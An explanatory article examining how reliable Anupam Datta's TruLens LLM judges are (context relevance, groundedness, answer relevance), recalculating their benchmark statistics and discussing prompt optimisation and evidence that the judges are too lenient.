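# Anupam Datta on the reliability of LLM-as-judge evaluation

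## How Datta's judges score an answer, and what he first claimed for them

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score the output of another AI system. Developers use these judges because an application produces more answers than anyone can read, and human graders are slow and expensive. But because the judge is also a language model, it may make the same kinds of mistakes as the system it scores. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist, has built LLM judges with colleagues since 2023 and compared their scores with labels from human readers.

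Datta taught at Carnegie Mellon University from 2007 to 2022 and became a tenured professor of computer science and electrical engineering there, according to *Anupam Datta*, his profile at the data company Snowflake. He co-founded TruEra, which made software for testing machine-learning models, and was its president and chief scientist from 2019 to 2024. He moved to Snowflake when it acquired TruEra, and he now leads AI research there. He did most of his work on judges with coauthors. Snowflake bought TruEra to add evaluation and monitoring to its own products, so the people who report that the judges are reliable gain if customers believe them.

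### Three scores for one answer

Language models invent things most often on narrow questions. In a 2023 video interview, Datta recalled that a co-founder had asked ChatGPT who founded TruEra. It named Datta correctly, but it also named two real people who had nothing to do with the founding and falsely said that SAP had bought the company in 2019. Companies want chatbots to answer similarly specific questions, such as how to fix a particular network fault.

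The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system stores a company's documents in short passages, finds the few that best match a question, and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model writes its answer from those passages, so a reader can trace the answer to a source. With RAG, the model makes things up less often, but it still does so. Datta explained in an online course he taught in 2023 that when the search returns too little, the model tends to fill the gap with what it learned in training.

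In the interview, Datta therefore wanted developers to run a battery of tests suited to their use before release, and to find and fix the blind spots. He also wanted them to keep evaluating the live system after release. This is hard to do with human graders, and nobody has a reference answer ready for a question that a customer has just typed.

In May 2023, TruEra launched TruLens, an open-source library for evaluating applications with what it called feedback functions (TruEra, 2023). Snowflake committed to keeping the library open after it acquired TruEra. A feedback function is any program that scores an application's inputs, outputs or intermediate results. Some don't need a large model. For example, a small classifier can check whether a reply is in the same language as the question. An LLM judge is a feedback function that combines a large language model with a prompt and some code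 around it.

Datta and colleagues settled on three scores for RAG systems, called the RAG triad. Context relevance measures how relevant each retrieved passage is to the question. Groundedness measures how well the passages support each claim in the answer. Answer relevance measures how well the answer addresses the question, whether or not it is correct.

The course Datta taught with Jerry Liu of LlamaIndex, a library for building RAG applications, illustrates all three judges with one example. An application answered questions from a booklet on careers in AI, including how altruism can be beneficial in building a career. The answer relevance judge gave the reply to that question 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The context relevance judge gave the two retrieved passages 0.5 and 0.7, an average of 0.6. In a record for the same question that Datta opened in the TruLens dashboard, the groundedness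 score was 0.5, because the judge had split the reply into four statements and found support for two. One of the unsupported statements was that altruism brings personal fulfilment and so helps a career. Datta said this might well be true, but nothing in the passages supported it.

So a reply that reads well and answers the question can still be half unsupported. Averaged over all the test questions, context relevance was the weakest score at 0.56, compared with 0.92 for answer relevance and 0.86 for groundedness. In such a case, Datta advised retrieving longer passages and scoring again. He said groundedness often rises along with context relevance, until the passages grow so long that irrelevant material gets into the answer.

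### Inside the 2025 judges

The judges in the course ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. By January 2025 Datta and colleagues had moved to GPT-4o and rewritten the prompts, which they published in Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics* (2025). Each prompt has up to five parts: a system prompt that gives the model its role ("You are an EXPERT SEARCH RESULT RATER"); criteria for high and low scores; sometimes a few worked examples; an output scale, which runs from 0 to 3 by default; and a user prompt containing the text to be scored. Code then extracts the number from the model's reply, checks it and normalises it, as TruLens' *Feedback Implementations* describes. The model runs at temperature 0 by default, which keeps random variation in its wording low.

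The context relevance judge receives the question and one passage at a time. Its criteria define all four scores. For a question, a 3 means the passage contains information that can answer it, a 2 means the passage has relevant information but not enough for an answer, a 1 means the connection is slight, and a 0 means there is no connection. The worked examples make the boundaries between scores clearer than the definitions do. For "Global warming and polar bears", a passage on where polar bears live earns a 2 because it centres on one of the two subjects. For a question about who directed *Pulp Fiction*, a passage on the origin of life earns a 0.

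Groundedness takes more steps to score. In *Grounding*, a Stanford lecture, Datta, Mitchell and Taly (2023) said that a source supports a statement if a reader would affirm "according to this source, the statement holds". An answer is grounded only if every claim in it passes this test, so checking starts by splitting the answer into claims. The lecture's example was a reply saying that the Tesla Model X has falcon-wing doors and that it was the best-selling car of 2022. The source material supports only the first claim, and a single verdict on the whole reply would not show that.

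In the 2025 version, either a simple sentence splitter or a language model splits the answer into claims. A language model then removes the trivial claims, meaning those without factual content. The lecture gives the example "Sure! I can help you with that". No document would support that sentence, so a judge that scored it would lower the score of an answer just for including it.

Each surviving claim goes to the judge together with all the retrieved passages. The lecture had described an older arrangement, in which a smaller model compared sentence *i* of the answer with each passage *j* separately and returned a support score $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The scores were then combined as

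$$s_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - s_{ij})$$

so that one strongly supporting passage is enough, and two passages at 0.5 each give 0.75. That design stumbles when a sentence joins two claims that sit in different passages, since neither passage supports the whole. Showing the judge every passage at once ought to help.

In both the lecture and the course, the answer's score is then the mean of its sentence scores. A mean is more lenient than the definition of groundedness, under which a single unsupported claim makes the whole answer ungrounded. If nine of an answer's ten claims are fully supported and one is invented, the answer still scores 0.9. The lecture slides mention multiplying the scores instead, which would give that answer a 0.

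The groundedness judge has to fill in a template with the claim, the location of the matching information in the source (or "NOTHING FOUND"), and the score, in that order. A language model writes from left to right, so its score can depend on the evidence only if the evidence comes first. Otherwise, it can only justify a score it has already given. The template also shows anyone debugging the system where to look in the source. TruLens users can switch written reasoning on or off for the other two judges, but Datta and colleagues made it compulsory for groundedness, the hardest of the three tasks. The criteria, whose wording they tuned with an optimisation procedure, also include warnings against being too harsh or too generous.

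The answer relevance judge receives only the question and the answer. An answer must address the entire question to earn a 3. One criterion assigns a 0 to any answer that is "confidently FALSE", which seems inconsistent with the statement in the same post that an incorrect answer can still count as perfectly relevant. Because the judge has no source to check the answer against, it can recognise a falsehood only from information already in the underlying model.

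The answer "I don't know" gets the full 3 for groundedness, on the reasoning that an admission of ignorance invents nothing, but 0 for answer relevance. Both rules are sensible, but neither score is safe to read alone, since an application that refused every question would have perfect groundedness. Context relevance helps to locate the fault. If the passages were irrelevant, the refusal was right and the lookup needs repair. If they were relevant, the model that writes the answers had what it needed and failed to use it.

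TruLens' unsigned page *The RAG Triad* goes much further, saying that an application with satisfactory scores on all three parts of the triad is "verified to be hallucination free up to the limit of its knowledge base". That would follow if the judges made no mistakes. Another unsigned TruLens page, *Evaluation Benchmarks*, acknowledges that the scores come from a model predicting text, that they can change with the wording of the prompt, and that the same input can produce different outputs.

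### The 80 to 85% claim

In the course, Datta compared LLM judges with the alternatives. He had the most confidence in labels from subject experts and thought them a good place to start, though they cost the most. Ratings from an application's own users are easier to collect, but he had less confidence in them because users may know less about the topic. Word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU, which count the words that two texts share, cost almost nothing but miss meaning, so they don't distinguish a river bank from a financial bank. LLM judges take the surrounding context into account and still run automatically, but TruLens' *Feedback Functions* warns that they can become quite expensive at scale and suggests medium-sized models as a compromise.

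Datta's case for trusting the judges rested on one result "from the research literature". He said that when several people rate the same item, they agree about 80% of the time, and that an LLM judge and a person agree about 80 to 85% of the time. He took this to suggest that LLM judges are quite comparable to human ones "for the benchmark data sets to which they have been applied". The documentation leaves out the limit to benchmark data sets and says only that such evaluations can agree with humans "at a very high rate".

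Datta did not name the study, but it is very probably *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The numbers match, and the TruLens benchmark page cites work titled "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge" as its inspiration. Zheng and colleagues had six chatbots answer 80 two-part questions. They showed pairs of answers to GPT-4 and to 58 people, mostly graduate students, and recorded which answer each preferred. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time.

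Those percentages exclude ties, and the researchers counted a pair as a tie if GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. This removes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people (859 of 1,343 remain). With ties included, GPT-4 still agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (66% versus 63%), but both rates are well below 80%. Guessing would give 33%.

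The task also differs from Datta's, since choosing between two chatbot answers is not the same as deciding whether a passage supports a claim. Zheng and colleagues also tried a design closer to his, in which GPT-4 scored each answer by itself, and it reached the same 85% without ties and 60% with them. But they tested those scores by converting them back into preferences. A judge that gave every answer one point too many would produce the same preferences as a perfectly calibrated one, except at the top of the scale. If a developer used that judge to block any answer below a 2, answers that deserved a 1 would get through.

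The 85% figure is for GPT-4, but the judges in Datta's course ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 83% of the time when ties were excluded, but only 54% when they were included. The researchers also padded 23 answers by repeating a list in other words. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

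The researchers also had GPT-4 judge answers to ten maths questions, with the answers shown in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When they had it work out its own solution first and then showed it that solution as a reference, failures dropped to 3 of 20. Datta's groundedness judge always has the retrieved passages as a reference, but his answer relevance judge has none, which is a reason to doubt how well it can apply the rule about confident falsehoods.

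### Why 80% agreement can mean very different things

Testing a judge against human labels goes by the name of meta-evaluation, and Datta and colleagues later did it with four measures that say more than raw agreement. Suppose that people have labelled a set of claims as grounded or ungrounded, and that the judge accepts some and rejects the rest. Precision is the share of the claims the judge accepts that people also accept. Recall is the share of the claims people accept that the judge accepts too. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, which stays low if either is low. Cohen's kappa starts from raw agreement and subtracts what chance would produce:

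$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the people each kept their own acceptance rate but assigned verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

Two invented cases of 100 claims show how much this matters. The judge and the human labels agree on exactly 80 claims in both.

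| | Half the claims grounded | Most claims grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Claims people call grounded | 50 | 90 |
| Claims the judge accepts | 60 | 86 |
| Accepted claims that are grounded | 45 | 78 |
| Ungrounded claims the judge rejects | 35 of 50 | 2 of 10 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.06 |

When half the claims are grounded, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. When 90% are grounded, two raters who almost always say yes will almost always agree, whatever they read. Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.788, and kappa falls to 0.012/0.212, or about 0.06.

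Precision and F1 are both higher in the case where the judge is close to useless. That judge misses eight of the ten ungrounded claims it is meant to catch. A program that accepted every claim would score even better on that set, with 90% agreement and an F1 of 0.95. Only its kappa, which would be exactly 0, would show that it can't tell grounded claims from ungrounded ones.

Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the mix of claims even when the judge stays the same. The judge from the balanced case accepts 90% of grounded claims and rejects 70% of ungrounded ones. On the set with 90 grounded claims, its raw agreement rises to 88% but its kappa falls to about 0.47. Kappas from data sets with different mixes are therefore hard to compare.

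Zheng and colleagues do not report kappa, but the same correction can be roughly applied to the figures behind Datta's claim by recalculating them with the chance levels the paper states. Without ties, 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people becomes 0.70, and 81% agreement among people becomes 0.62. With ties, the two values are about 0.49 and 0.45. Datta's comparison holds in both cases, because GPT-4 agreed with a human rater on these questions about as well as a second human did. That result depends on which chatbots were compared, since agreement between GPT-4 and people ranged from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

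An 80% figure doesn't show how many unsupported claims a judge accepts, or whether a 3 from the judge means the same as a 3 from a careful reader. Checking this for the groundedness judge requires claims that people have labelled one by one, including enough ungrounded ones to show whether the judge catches them.

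## Testing the three judges against human labels

### Early tests and the ranking argument

TruLens' *Groundedness Evaluations* describes the first test of the groundedness judge, which used only five cases from SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries that people had rated from 1 to 5 for consistency with the original article. Checking a summary against an article is much like checking an answer against retrieved passages. The developers rescaled the human ratings so that the top mark became 1, then measured how far the judge's scores were from them on average. This mean absolute error was 0.088 with GPT-4, 0.186 with GPT-3.5 and 0.239 with a model from Hugging Face.

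All five summaries were of one CNN story about a lawsuit over gifts from the former basketball-team owner Donald Sterling. Their human scores were 0.2, 0.47, 0.93, 1 and 1. Giving every summary 0.93 without reading it would have produced an error of 0.27, recalculated from those scores, which is only slightly higher than the Hugging Face model's error.

A later SummEval table from TruLens covers more models, with mean absolute errors of 0.055 for Llama 3 70B, 0.058 for GPT-4o, 0.076 for Snowflake's own Arctic model and 0.341 for Mixtral 8x7B. TruLens also used MeetingBank, a set of meeting summaries, to test LLM judges on rating how fully a summary covers the main points. GPT-4o did slightly worse on this test (0.184) than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.171). Mean absolute error doesn't show whether a judge is too generous or too harsh, which a developer would need to know to correct it.

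Human ratings on a scale are also expensive to collect, and many search benchmarks record only whether a passage is relevant. The developers therefore proposed another kind of test for the context relevance judge in TruLens' *Context Relevance Benchmarking*. They treated the judge as a recommender system and asked whether it ranks passages in the order that people would. They argued that doing so reliably is "a sufficient proxy to trustworthiness". They set up the test with five models and 500 question-passage pairs from MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries. Their measures included whether a relevant passage ranked first and how many of the relevant passages ranked in the top five.

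A good ranking is enough if the scores are only used to sort passages, but not if a developer sets a cut-off. Suppose a judge gives three passages 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and only the first is relevant. The ranking is perfect, but a filter that keeps everything above 0.5 also keeps the two irrelevant passages. The average context relevance would be 0.8, even though most of what the search returned was irrelevant.

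The developers asked what a 0.9 means, and whether a 0.7 from one model means the same as a 0.7 from another. You can't answer either question from ranking, which is presumably why they also measured calibration. They used expected calibration error, which groups items by score and compares the average score in each group with the share that people called relevant. In the example, if each score forms its own group, the gaps are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7, which average to an error of 0.53, where 0 would be perfect.

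### The January 2025 benchmark

For the benchmark Snowflake published in January 2025, Datta and colleagues reduced the human labels to yes or no and ran all three judges on GPT-4o.

They tested groundedness on 11,000 held-out examples from LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 data sets of claims labelled as supported or unsupported by a source text. The baselines were Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained specifically for this task, and the faithfulness judge from MLflow, an open-source machine-learning library.

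For context relevance, Datta and colleagues sampled passages from the 2021 and 2022 editions of TREC-DL, a search competition in which human assessors grade each passage from 0 to 3. Following the competition's rule, they counted 2 and 3 as relevant and 0 and 1 as irrelevant. One baseline was UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of Microsoft Bing's relevance assessor by Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024). The other was MLflow's relevance judge, which normally also takes a generated answer as input. TREC-DL has no generated answers, so Datta and colleagues used retrieved text instead.

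For answer relevance, they used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. They counted each question's reference answer as relevant. To get irrelevant answers, they shuffled the reference answers so that each question received the answer to a different one. They kept the two classes equal in size.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
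| **Groundedness (LLM-AggreFact)** | | | | |
| TruLens | 0.783 | 0.852 | 0.808 | 0.536 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.761 | 0.804 | 0.777 | 0.553 |
| MLflow | 0.669 | 0.890 | 0.755 | 0.416 |
| **Context relevance (TREC-DL)** | | | | |
| TruLens | 0.513 | 0.866 | 0.644 | 0.477 |
| UMBRELA | 0.600 | 0.645 | 0.622 | 0.453 |
| MLflow | 0.597 | 0.689 | 0.640 | 0.487 |
| **Answer relevance (HotpotQA)** | | | | |
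| TruLens | 0.992 | 0.655 | 0.789 | 0.605 |
| MLflow | 1.000 | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.665 |

The groundedness scores come from examples that the team had kept out of its prompt tuning. The team apparently did not set aside examples for the context relevance and answer relevance judges. According to Snowflake's companion post, *Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad*, the team tuned prompts on part of a data set and then reported final results on all of it. The scores for these two judges may therefore be slightly too high.

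### Groundedness

According to the human labels, 78% of the claims that the groundedness judge accepted were grounded, and it accepted 85% of all the grounded claims. It was more often too lenient than too strict, accepting 1,088 ungrounded claims and rejecting 624 grounded ones in the companion post's count.

Snowflake wrote that the TruLens judge beats MiniCheck "on all three metrics", meaning precision, recall and F1, but its Cohen's kappa is lower, at 0.536 against MiniCheck's 0.553. If both had judged a single pool of claims, the reported precision and recall would mean that the TruLens judge accepted more of the grounded claims and fewer of the ungrounded ones, and its kappa would have to be higher too. The most likely explanation for the lower kappa is that the team averaged each measure over the 11 component data sets. That would also explain why the reported F1 of 0.808 is slightly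 below the harmonic mean of the reported precision and recall, which is 0.816. Either way, the two judges perform about equally well, which is a respectable result for a general-purpose model with a good prompt against a model trained for the job.

The human labels are not perfect either. *Verify with Caution* (2025), a study of automatic fact-checkers on LLM-AggreFact, lists inaccurate or ambiguous labels as a possible flaw in its own analysis. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), four language models flagged cases with suspect labels in fact-verification benchmarks, and five of the paper's authors checked them. The team found enough to build one data set with corrected labels and another of only ambiguous cases.

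The most informative outside test is *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), which compared GPT-4o with human judges from the US standards agency NIST on answers from 45 RAG systems. One of the paper's six authors worked at Snowflake, which also paid for part of the research. GPT-4o and the human judges each decided whether a cited passage gave a sentence full, partial or no support. On 6,742 sentences that people judged from scratch, GPT-4o chose the same label 56% of the time. Correcting for chance with the published label totals gives a kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o found no support in 1,211 cases, and the NIST judges in 2,338.

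Some of GPT-4o's apparent leniency was due to human inattention. The researchers had another person reread a sample of the disagreements without relying on either verdict. For the sentences judged from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the NIST judge only 31%. Some NIST judges had overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a long passage. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as giving partial support to a sentence that only shared a passage's theme. One rereader can't settle who was right overall.

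In a second condition, the NIST judges saw GPT-4o's label before giving theirs, and agreement rose to 72%. The topics were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, if people build a test set by correcting a model's labels, it will probably overstate the model's accuracy.

Two outside tests ran TruLens itself. *RAG-Zeval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair with access to the page and the other without it. Two people had chosen the more faithful answer, agreeing 95% of the time. With GPT-4o, TruLens gave the better answer a strictly higher score in 90% of pairs and tied the rest. The word-overlap metric ROUGE-L also got 90%. TruLens did worse with other models, scoring the better answer strictly higher in only 72% of pairs with Llama 3.1 70B and 68% with Qwen2.5 72B. Like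 the MS MARCO test, this one checks only whether answers are ranked correctly, so it can't show whether the scores themselves are too high.

The other test, now mostly of historical interest, gave much worse results. In *RAGBench*, Friel, Belyi and Sanyal (2024), who all worked at Galileo, a company that sells evaluation tools, compared evaluators on 12 data sets ranging from medical research to legal contracts. They measured how often an evaluator gives an invented answer a worse score than a grounded one, where guessing would give 0.5. TruLens ranged from 0.40 on legal contracts to 0.70 on questions written by experts, averaging about 0.59. RAGAS, another library of LLM judges, averaged 0.60. A much smaller model the researchers had trained on RAGBench averaged 0.79.

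These figures predate the 2025 prompts, so they don't describe the judge that Datta and colleagues benchmarked. The trained model also had an advantage, because GPT-4 wrote both its training labels and the test labels. In a revised version of the paper, Friel and colleagues reported that GPT-4's labels matched human labels 93% of the time on questions about a Jeep manual, which is reassuring but covers only one of the 12 data sets.

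A simpler GPT-4o-mini judge did better in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025). It was one of the two best methods for catching incorrect answers on three of six data sets, including both financial ones. The strongest method overall was a product of Cleanlab, which hosts the study's code. However, Sardana measured whether answers were correct, and an answer can be wrong even when the passages support it.

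The problem persists with newer models. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge a policy assistant for students. On a scale from 0 to 2, the judge's average groundedness score was 1.667 and the human average was 1.632, but kappa was only 0.400. The judge and the people gave similar numbers of high and low scores, but often to different answers. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a GPT-5.1 judge's average score on 50 answers was 0.02 higher than one human expert's and 0.06 higher than another's.

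### Context relevance

The context relevance judge has the lowest precision in the benchmark. It finds 87% of the relevant passages, but nearly half of the passages it accepts are irrelevant according to the human assessors. Snowflake presented this as a good trade-off because the higher recall raises F1 above both baselines. The judge's F1 is 0.004 higher than MLflow's, but MLflow has the higher kappa.

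Precision depends heavily on the share of passages that are relevant. The printed precision, recall and kappa imply that about a quarter of the sampled passages were relevant and that the judge accepted roughly 28% of the irrelevant ones. If half the passages had been relevant, the same judge would have had a precision of about 0.75. A developer with a good search engine would therefore see fewer false acceptances than the benchmark suggests, and one with a poor search engine would see more.

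Part of the trouble may be that the two scales differ. The TruLens prompt allows a 2 for a passage that doesn't answer the question. TREC-DL's scale, as *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) describes it, assigns a 1 to a passage that seems related but doesn't answer the question, and a 2 only if the passage contains some answer. So a judge that follows its prompt exactly will give a 2 to many passages that the human assessors graded 1. The benchmark counts each of these as a false acceptance, because it treats only grades of 2 and above as relevant. The judge's score was within one grade of the human one 89% of the time, which fits this explanation. But it is easy to do well on that measure, since a program that gave every passage a 1 would miss by more than one grade only on the 3s.

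Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, found a similar effect in ordinary question answering. They had people label 900 answers as factually correct or not, then gave seven LLM judges different instructions. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the judge agreed with people more when instructed to assess factual correctness, the standard used for the human labels, rather than support from a reference answer. Using a stronger model did not by itself remove the bias. Some of the TruLens judge's apparent leniency could therefore come from its instructions, and that part would disappear if the prompt and the labels used the same definition.

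Mismatched scales probably don't explain all of the leniency, because other relevance judges are lenient too. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on earlier TREC-DL data, using prompts adapted from UMBRELA. The models graded between 45% and 67% of passages too high and only 5% to 12% too low. They were about as confident in their false acceptances as in their correct ones, so their confidence didn't help identify the mistakes. Because these models are small, the size of their error is weak evidence about GPT-4o. Larger systems haven't solved the task either. In the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), the best of 36 automatic runs reached an agreement of only 0.30 to 0.34 with human assessors.

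RAGBench also reports large errors for TruLens on relevance, between 0.45 and 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. These errors are mostly not evidence that the judge is inaccurate, because RAGBench and TruLens define relevance differently. Friel and colleagues defined it as the fraction of the retrieved text that is useful. If one sentence in ten answers the question, their label is 0.1, while the TruLens judge should give a score of 1 because the passage contains the answer.

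A judge can also become unreliable when a developer uses it to improve the search engine it scores. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) cites work by Clarke and Dietz showing that UMBRELA stops being a reliable evaluator when used in this circular way. Datta's advice to adjust the retrieval and score again could create a similar loop if nobody checks the improved system against fresh human labels.

### Answer relevance

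The precision of 0.99 on HotpotQA is weak evidence of the judge's reliability, because the irrelevant answers were easy to spot. If someone asks which director made a film and the reply is the population of a city, almost any judge will reject it. Real systems fail in less obvious ways that the benchmark doesn't include, such as answering half of a question or naming the wrong director.

The recall is more surprising, because the judge rejected 34.5% of the correct answers on what Snowflake called the most straightforward of the three tasks. The post doesn't explain why. One possible cause is the rule about confident falsehoods, which required GPT-4o to reject a reference answer if it wrongly judged that answer false. The benchmark never pairs a question with a plausible but wrong answer, so it can't show whether the judge follows this rule or the post's looser definition of relevance.

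*The RAT* (2026) gives some idea of what happens with harder cases. It also used HotpotQA, but compared judges running on GPT-4o-mini with human annotations of a RAG system's retrieval and answers. The judges correctly passed most of the successes but also passed a substantial share of the failures, so they overstated how well the system worked. In Snowflake's benchmark, by contrast, the judge passed almost no bad answers and failed many good ones. *The RAT* used a different model and prompts, so it doesn't directly test TruLens.

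The printed kappa of 0.605 also appears to be wrong. When the two classes are equal in size, chance agreement is 0.5 however often the judge says yes. Raw agreement is the average of recall and the share of irrelevant answers rejected, so the formula for kappa reduces to

$$\kappa = 2p_o - 1 = \text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate}$$

A precision of 0.992 with a recall of 0.655 implies a false-positive rate of about 0.005, and therefore a kappa of 0.65. For MLflow, which had no false positives, the formula gives 0.665, as printed. The companion post reports a recall of 0.605 and perfect precision for the TruLens judge before optimisation, which gives a kappa of 0.605. So the table seems to combine the new judge's precision, recall and F1 with the old judge's kappa, which makes the new judge look slightly worse than it was.

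### How good is a kappa of 0.5?

Snowflake described its kappas as ranging from "high moderate to substantial agreement". By the usual convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. Groundedness (0.54) and context relevance (0.48) are both moderate, with context relevance in the lower half of that range. Only answer relevance, recalculated as 0.65, is substantial, and its test was by far the easiest.

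These bands are only a convention. A better standard is how well two people agree on the same items. In the chatbot comparisons by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Snowflake's benchmark has no figure for human agreement, but *NormasTCU* (2026), a Portuguese-language test of relevance judges, reports one. In that test, every pairing of a model and a person agreed less (kappa 0.32 to 0.53) than any pair of human annotators did (0.55 to 0.73). Those kappas give partial credit for near misses, so they can't be compared directly with Snowflake's.

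The models in that test agreed with one another more closely, at 0.63 to 0.91. When Thakur and colleagues gave their disputed sentences to Llama 3.1 405B, it also agreed with GPT-4o far more often than with the NIST judges. A developer who checks one LLM judge against another may therefore find strong agreement even where both differ from human readers.

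## Correcting a judge that is too lenient

The judges that Datta and colleagues benchmarked in January 2025 used corrected prompts. With its earlier prompt, the groundedness judge accepted 88% of the grounded claims in LLM-AggreFact, but its precision was only 0.624, meaning that more than a third of the claims it accepted were ungrounded according to the human labels. The earlier context relevance judge had higher recall, at 0.903, but lower precision, at 0.472. In a February 2025 post, Snowflake described how the team had corrected the prompts, and concluded that LLM judges tend to be more lenient than people.

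That conclusion fits only two of the three judges. The earlier judge for answer relevance accepted none of the shuffled answers and rejected 39.5% of the correct ones, so it was too strict.

Outside evidence also shows that judges of groundedness are lenient. In *Verify with Caution*, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 34.1% of the ungrounded claims and rejected 12.1% of the grounded ones, averaged over the data sets in LLM-AggreFact. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, was also lenient, accepting 30.6% of the ungrounded claims and rejecting 16.0% of the grounded ones. The checkers had particular trouble with ungrounded claims that copied much of the source's wording. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of these. A judge that relies on word overlap can easily accept a sentence copied from the source with one detail changed.

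Datta and colleagues decided to raise the groundedness judge's precision first. A false pass leads the user to think that a document supports a claim when it doesn't, and few people will check a claim that has passed. A false rejection usually means a few minutes of reading for a developer, though it does more harm if the application automatically blocks whatever the judge rejects.

### Eval-guided optimisation in five steps

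A prompt optimiser is a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and tests each new version. Datta and colleagues used benchmark results to decide what the optimiser should fix, a method they called eval-guided optimisation.

They first ran the judge on the benchmark, which revealed its low precision. They then looked for a part of the data where the problem was worse, which was easy because LLM-AggreFact consists of 11 data sets. They chose RAGTruth, where precision was 0.57 and there were plenty of examples. RAGTruth contains news summaries, answers to search questions and descriptions of businesses, all written by language models.

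A judge can have low precision on a slice because few of the claims there are grounded, even if it isn't especially lenient. In *Verify with Caution*, GPT-4 Turbo passed 23% to 35% of the ungrounded claims in the four parts of RAGTruth, compared with 71% in a set of CNN summaries. RAGTruth may therefore not have been the slice where the judge was most lenient.

The third step was to construct a loss function, which turns the judge's mistakes into a number for the optimiser to reduce. Datta and colleagues described what they wanted in words and had GPT-4o write a function that returned a loss between 0 and 1 and penalised false passes more heavily. A simple function of this kind, given here as an illustration, would be

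$$L = \frac{w \cdot FP + FN}{w \cdot N_u + N_g}$$

where $FP$ is the number of false passes among $N_u$ ungrounded claims, $FN$ is the number of false rejections among $N_g$ grounded ones, and $w$ is how many false rejections one false pass is worth. If $w$ is 3 and the two kinds of claim are equally common, a judge that accepts everything has a loss of 0.75 and one that rejects everything has a loss of 0.25. The weight therefore pushes the judge towards strictness, and too high a weight would reward a judge for rejecting nearly everything.

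In the fourth step they ran TextGrad, an optimiser that imitates neural network training but uses written criticism instead of numerical gradients. A language model generates criticism of the judge's verdicts and instructions for changing the prompt, which TextGrad then uses to rewrite it.

After 15 rounds on the RAGTruth slice, TextGrad had added two sentences to the groundedness criteria. One begins "Be cautious of false positives" and reserves high scores for claims with clear supporting evidence. The other works against this by telling the judge to consider indirect or implicit evidence, so that it doesn't penalise claims that may be factual. The prompt that Snowflake released also warns against mistaking indirect evidence for direct support, but the published list of edits omits this warning.

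A person could have written these sentences in a minute. Snowflake did not report how well a handwritten warning would have worked, or which of the added sentences caused the improvement. The experiment therefore shows that the new prompt is better, but not that finding it requires an optimiser.

The last step was to test the new prompt on the 11,000 held-out examples, where precision rose to 0.783 and recall fell from 0.878 to 0.852.

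### What the exchange of errors means for a user

On the held-out examples, false passes fell from 2,504 to 1,088 and false rejections rose from 561 to 624. The new prompt avoided about 22 false passes for each false rejection it added.

That ratio depends on the benchmark's unusually large share of ungrounded claims. The printed scores imply that roughly 4,500 of the 11,000 claims were grounded. If so, the judge's false-pass rate fell from about 39% to 17%, and its false-rejection rate rose from about 12.5% to 14%. The table applies those rates to an application in which 95% of claims are grounded.

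| Errors per 1,000 claims (recalculated) | Earlier prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark mix** | | |
| False passes | 228 | 99 |
| False rejections | 51 | 57 |
| **95% of claims grounded** | | |
| False passes | 19 | 8 |
| False rejections | 118 | 132 |

In the better application, the new prompt prevents about 11 false passes and adds about 13 false rejections. This is still worthwhile if a false pass does much more harm than a false rejection, as it would in medical or legal advice. But a developer who investigated each rejection would find that most of the rejected claims were grounded.

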